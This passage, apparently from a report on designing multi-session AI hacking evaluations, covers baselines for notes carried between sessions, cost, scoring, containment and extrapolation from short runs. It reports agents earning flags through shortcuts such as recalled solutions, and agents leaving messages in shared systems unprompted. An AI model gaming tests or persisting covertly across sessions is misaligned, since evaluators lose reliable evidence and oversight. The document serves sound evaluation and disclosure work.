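If an evaluator compared the 60% with a single session's 10%, they would credit the notes with all 50 percentage points of the difference. In this example, 31 of those points come from the extra attempts and 19 from the notes. If the agent with notes had also scored 41%, the notes would have added nothing, even though its success rate would have been about four times that of a single session.

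The evaluator has to run this baseline rather than calculate it, because tasks differ in difficulty. A 10% average could mean that the agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. With five attempts at each task, it would still solve only 10% of them. The formula gives the highest rate that independent attempts could reach with that average, so relying on it could hide a real benefit of the notes.

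The other comparisons measure different things:

- Notes against the long run (60% and 50%) shows the overall effect of dividing the work. The agent loses whatever it failed to write down, but a fresh start can also rescue it from a bad plan. Here the fresh starts help more than the losses hurt.
- The changed network against the unchanged one (45% and 60%) shows how much the agent loses when some of its notes go out of date.
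- The changed network against no notes (45% and 41%) shows whether partly outdated notes are still better than none.

The last two comparisons are fair only if the changes don't themselves make the network harder to attack. To check this, the evaluator can also run agents without notes on the changed network. The evaluator can simulate a two-day gap in seconds by changing a password and moving the network's clock forward, since the agent has no other way of knowing how long it was away.

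### Cost, long tasks and scoring

An evaluator needs about 110 attempts in each condition, or 440 across all four, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between success rates of 41% and 60%. The 440 attempts would cost $4,400 at $10 each, the average in UK AISI's experiment with a limit of 50 million tokens. They would cost about $74,000 at $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. A government institute could afford either total, but many academic groups could afford only the cheaper one.

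Suitable tasks may be harder to find than funding. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's software tests had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for the long ones. As a result, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours, had a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

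METR has since added harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If hacking followed the same trend, the horizon would grow about 2.6-fold during the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A difficult range could therefore become easy for models before it is finished.

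The November report is mainly relevant to scoring, because METR included tasks that a program can't mark. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An intrusion involves similar judgements, such as which of ten thousand stolen documents matter. The report doesn't show how well an agent resumes an attack after two days.

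Even a flag can be poor evidence that an agent carried out a real attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) reconstructed what agents had done in hacking tests and could confirm a real attack behind only 62 to 87% of the flags they found. Some of the others came from shortcuts, such as remembering a published solution. In a test with several sessions, a shortcut in the first could make all the later ones look successful.

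Partial scores can help when few agents reach the goal, but the choice of what to reward matters. Lin and colleagues added points for technical difficulty to points for severity, and deducted points when a participant confirmed a weakness without exploiting it. A better partial score for a test of memory might combine how many recorded facts are correct with how much work the next session has to repeat. KC and Budathoki found that notes saved their coding agents much more work than the agents' success rates showed.

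### Keeping a long test running and contained

Longer runs are more likely to be interrupted by a fault. GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy lasted roughly 500 hours in total, and an infrastructure fault ended one of them. If faults occur once every 500 hours, a continuous two-week run would have about a 49% chance of being interrupted. One fault is very little evidence for that rate, but dividing the work into sessions would help whatever the true rate is, because the evaluator could restart from the last saved notes and network state.

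Each attempt needs a separate store for notes that the evaluator can read, and the evaluator has to check that nothing else survives between sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages in shared systems without any help from the designers. If agents in the condition without notes did the same, the baseline would be invalid, and the evaluator might conclude that memory makes no difference.

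A test on a live network also needs people to supervise it for safety. Lin and colleagues had someone watching the agents at all times while a member of the IT department monitored the network, and they could stop an agent in three independent ways. A two-week test would require staffing both roles for 336 hours. A simulated network needs much less supervision, which is a good reason to use one even if it is less realistic.

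### Can short runs predict long ones?

It is risky to predict how AI will perform on long tasks from results on short ones alone. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, length barely affected how difficult they were for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. An evaluator who used only tasks of up to half an hour might conclude that length barely matters and greatly overestimate how well AI would do on a task of several days.

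The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times behind METR's figures, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in those human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Evaluators can therefore be much more confident about how fast models are improving than about whether a particular model can do a week's work.

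Short runs are more useful if they start from the notes of real earlier sessions. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the agent completes each one 90% of the time when the evaluator supplies accurate notes. The predicted success rate for the whole attack is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. But if real sessions leave accurate notes only 80% of the time, and the agent completes only half of the stages it starts from inaccurate notes, its average success rate per stage falls to 82% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). If the quality of the notes varies independently from stage to stage, the predicted rate for the whole attack is 0.82⁵, or 37%.

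The evaluator has to run real handovers to measure the 80% and the 50%, but each run needs only two consecutive stages. This would take much less work than running hundreds of complete campaigns. It would miss errors that appear only after several sessions, so the evaluator should also run at least a few complete campaigns to check the prediction.

### How capped results enter risk decisions

Capped results already support model classifications, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Success in a capped run can justify such a rating, but failure gives much less reason for reassurance. An agent that fails all 12 of its runs could still have a true success rate as high as 22%, by the same arithmetic as for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes. At that rate, an intruder who made five independent attempts with the agent would succeed at least once 71% of the time (1 − 0.78⁵), and good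 notes might raise that further. A company that cites such a failure as evidence of low risk should also report how many attempts it made, how long they lasted and whether the agent could keep anything between them.

Disclosure is often worse than this. Most of the sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit, and OpenAI removed the budgets from the investigation of its July incident. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers AI research rather than hacking, shows a partial remedy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

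Readers of METR's assessment still can't check the conclusions, but they know roughly what is missing. A company that had to keep the details of an attack secret could likewise tell readers roughly what was missing from its report on a cyber test. It would rarely need to withhold the token limit or the rules for carrying notes between sessions, because they give an intruder almost no help.
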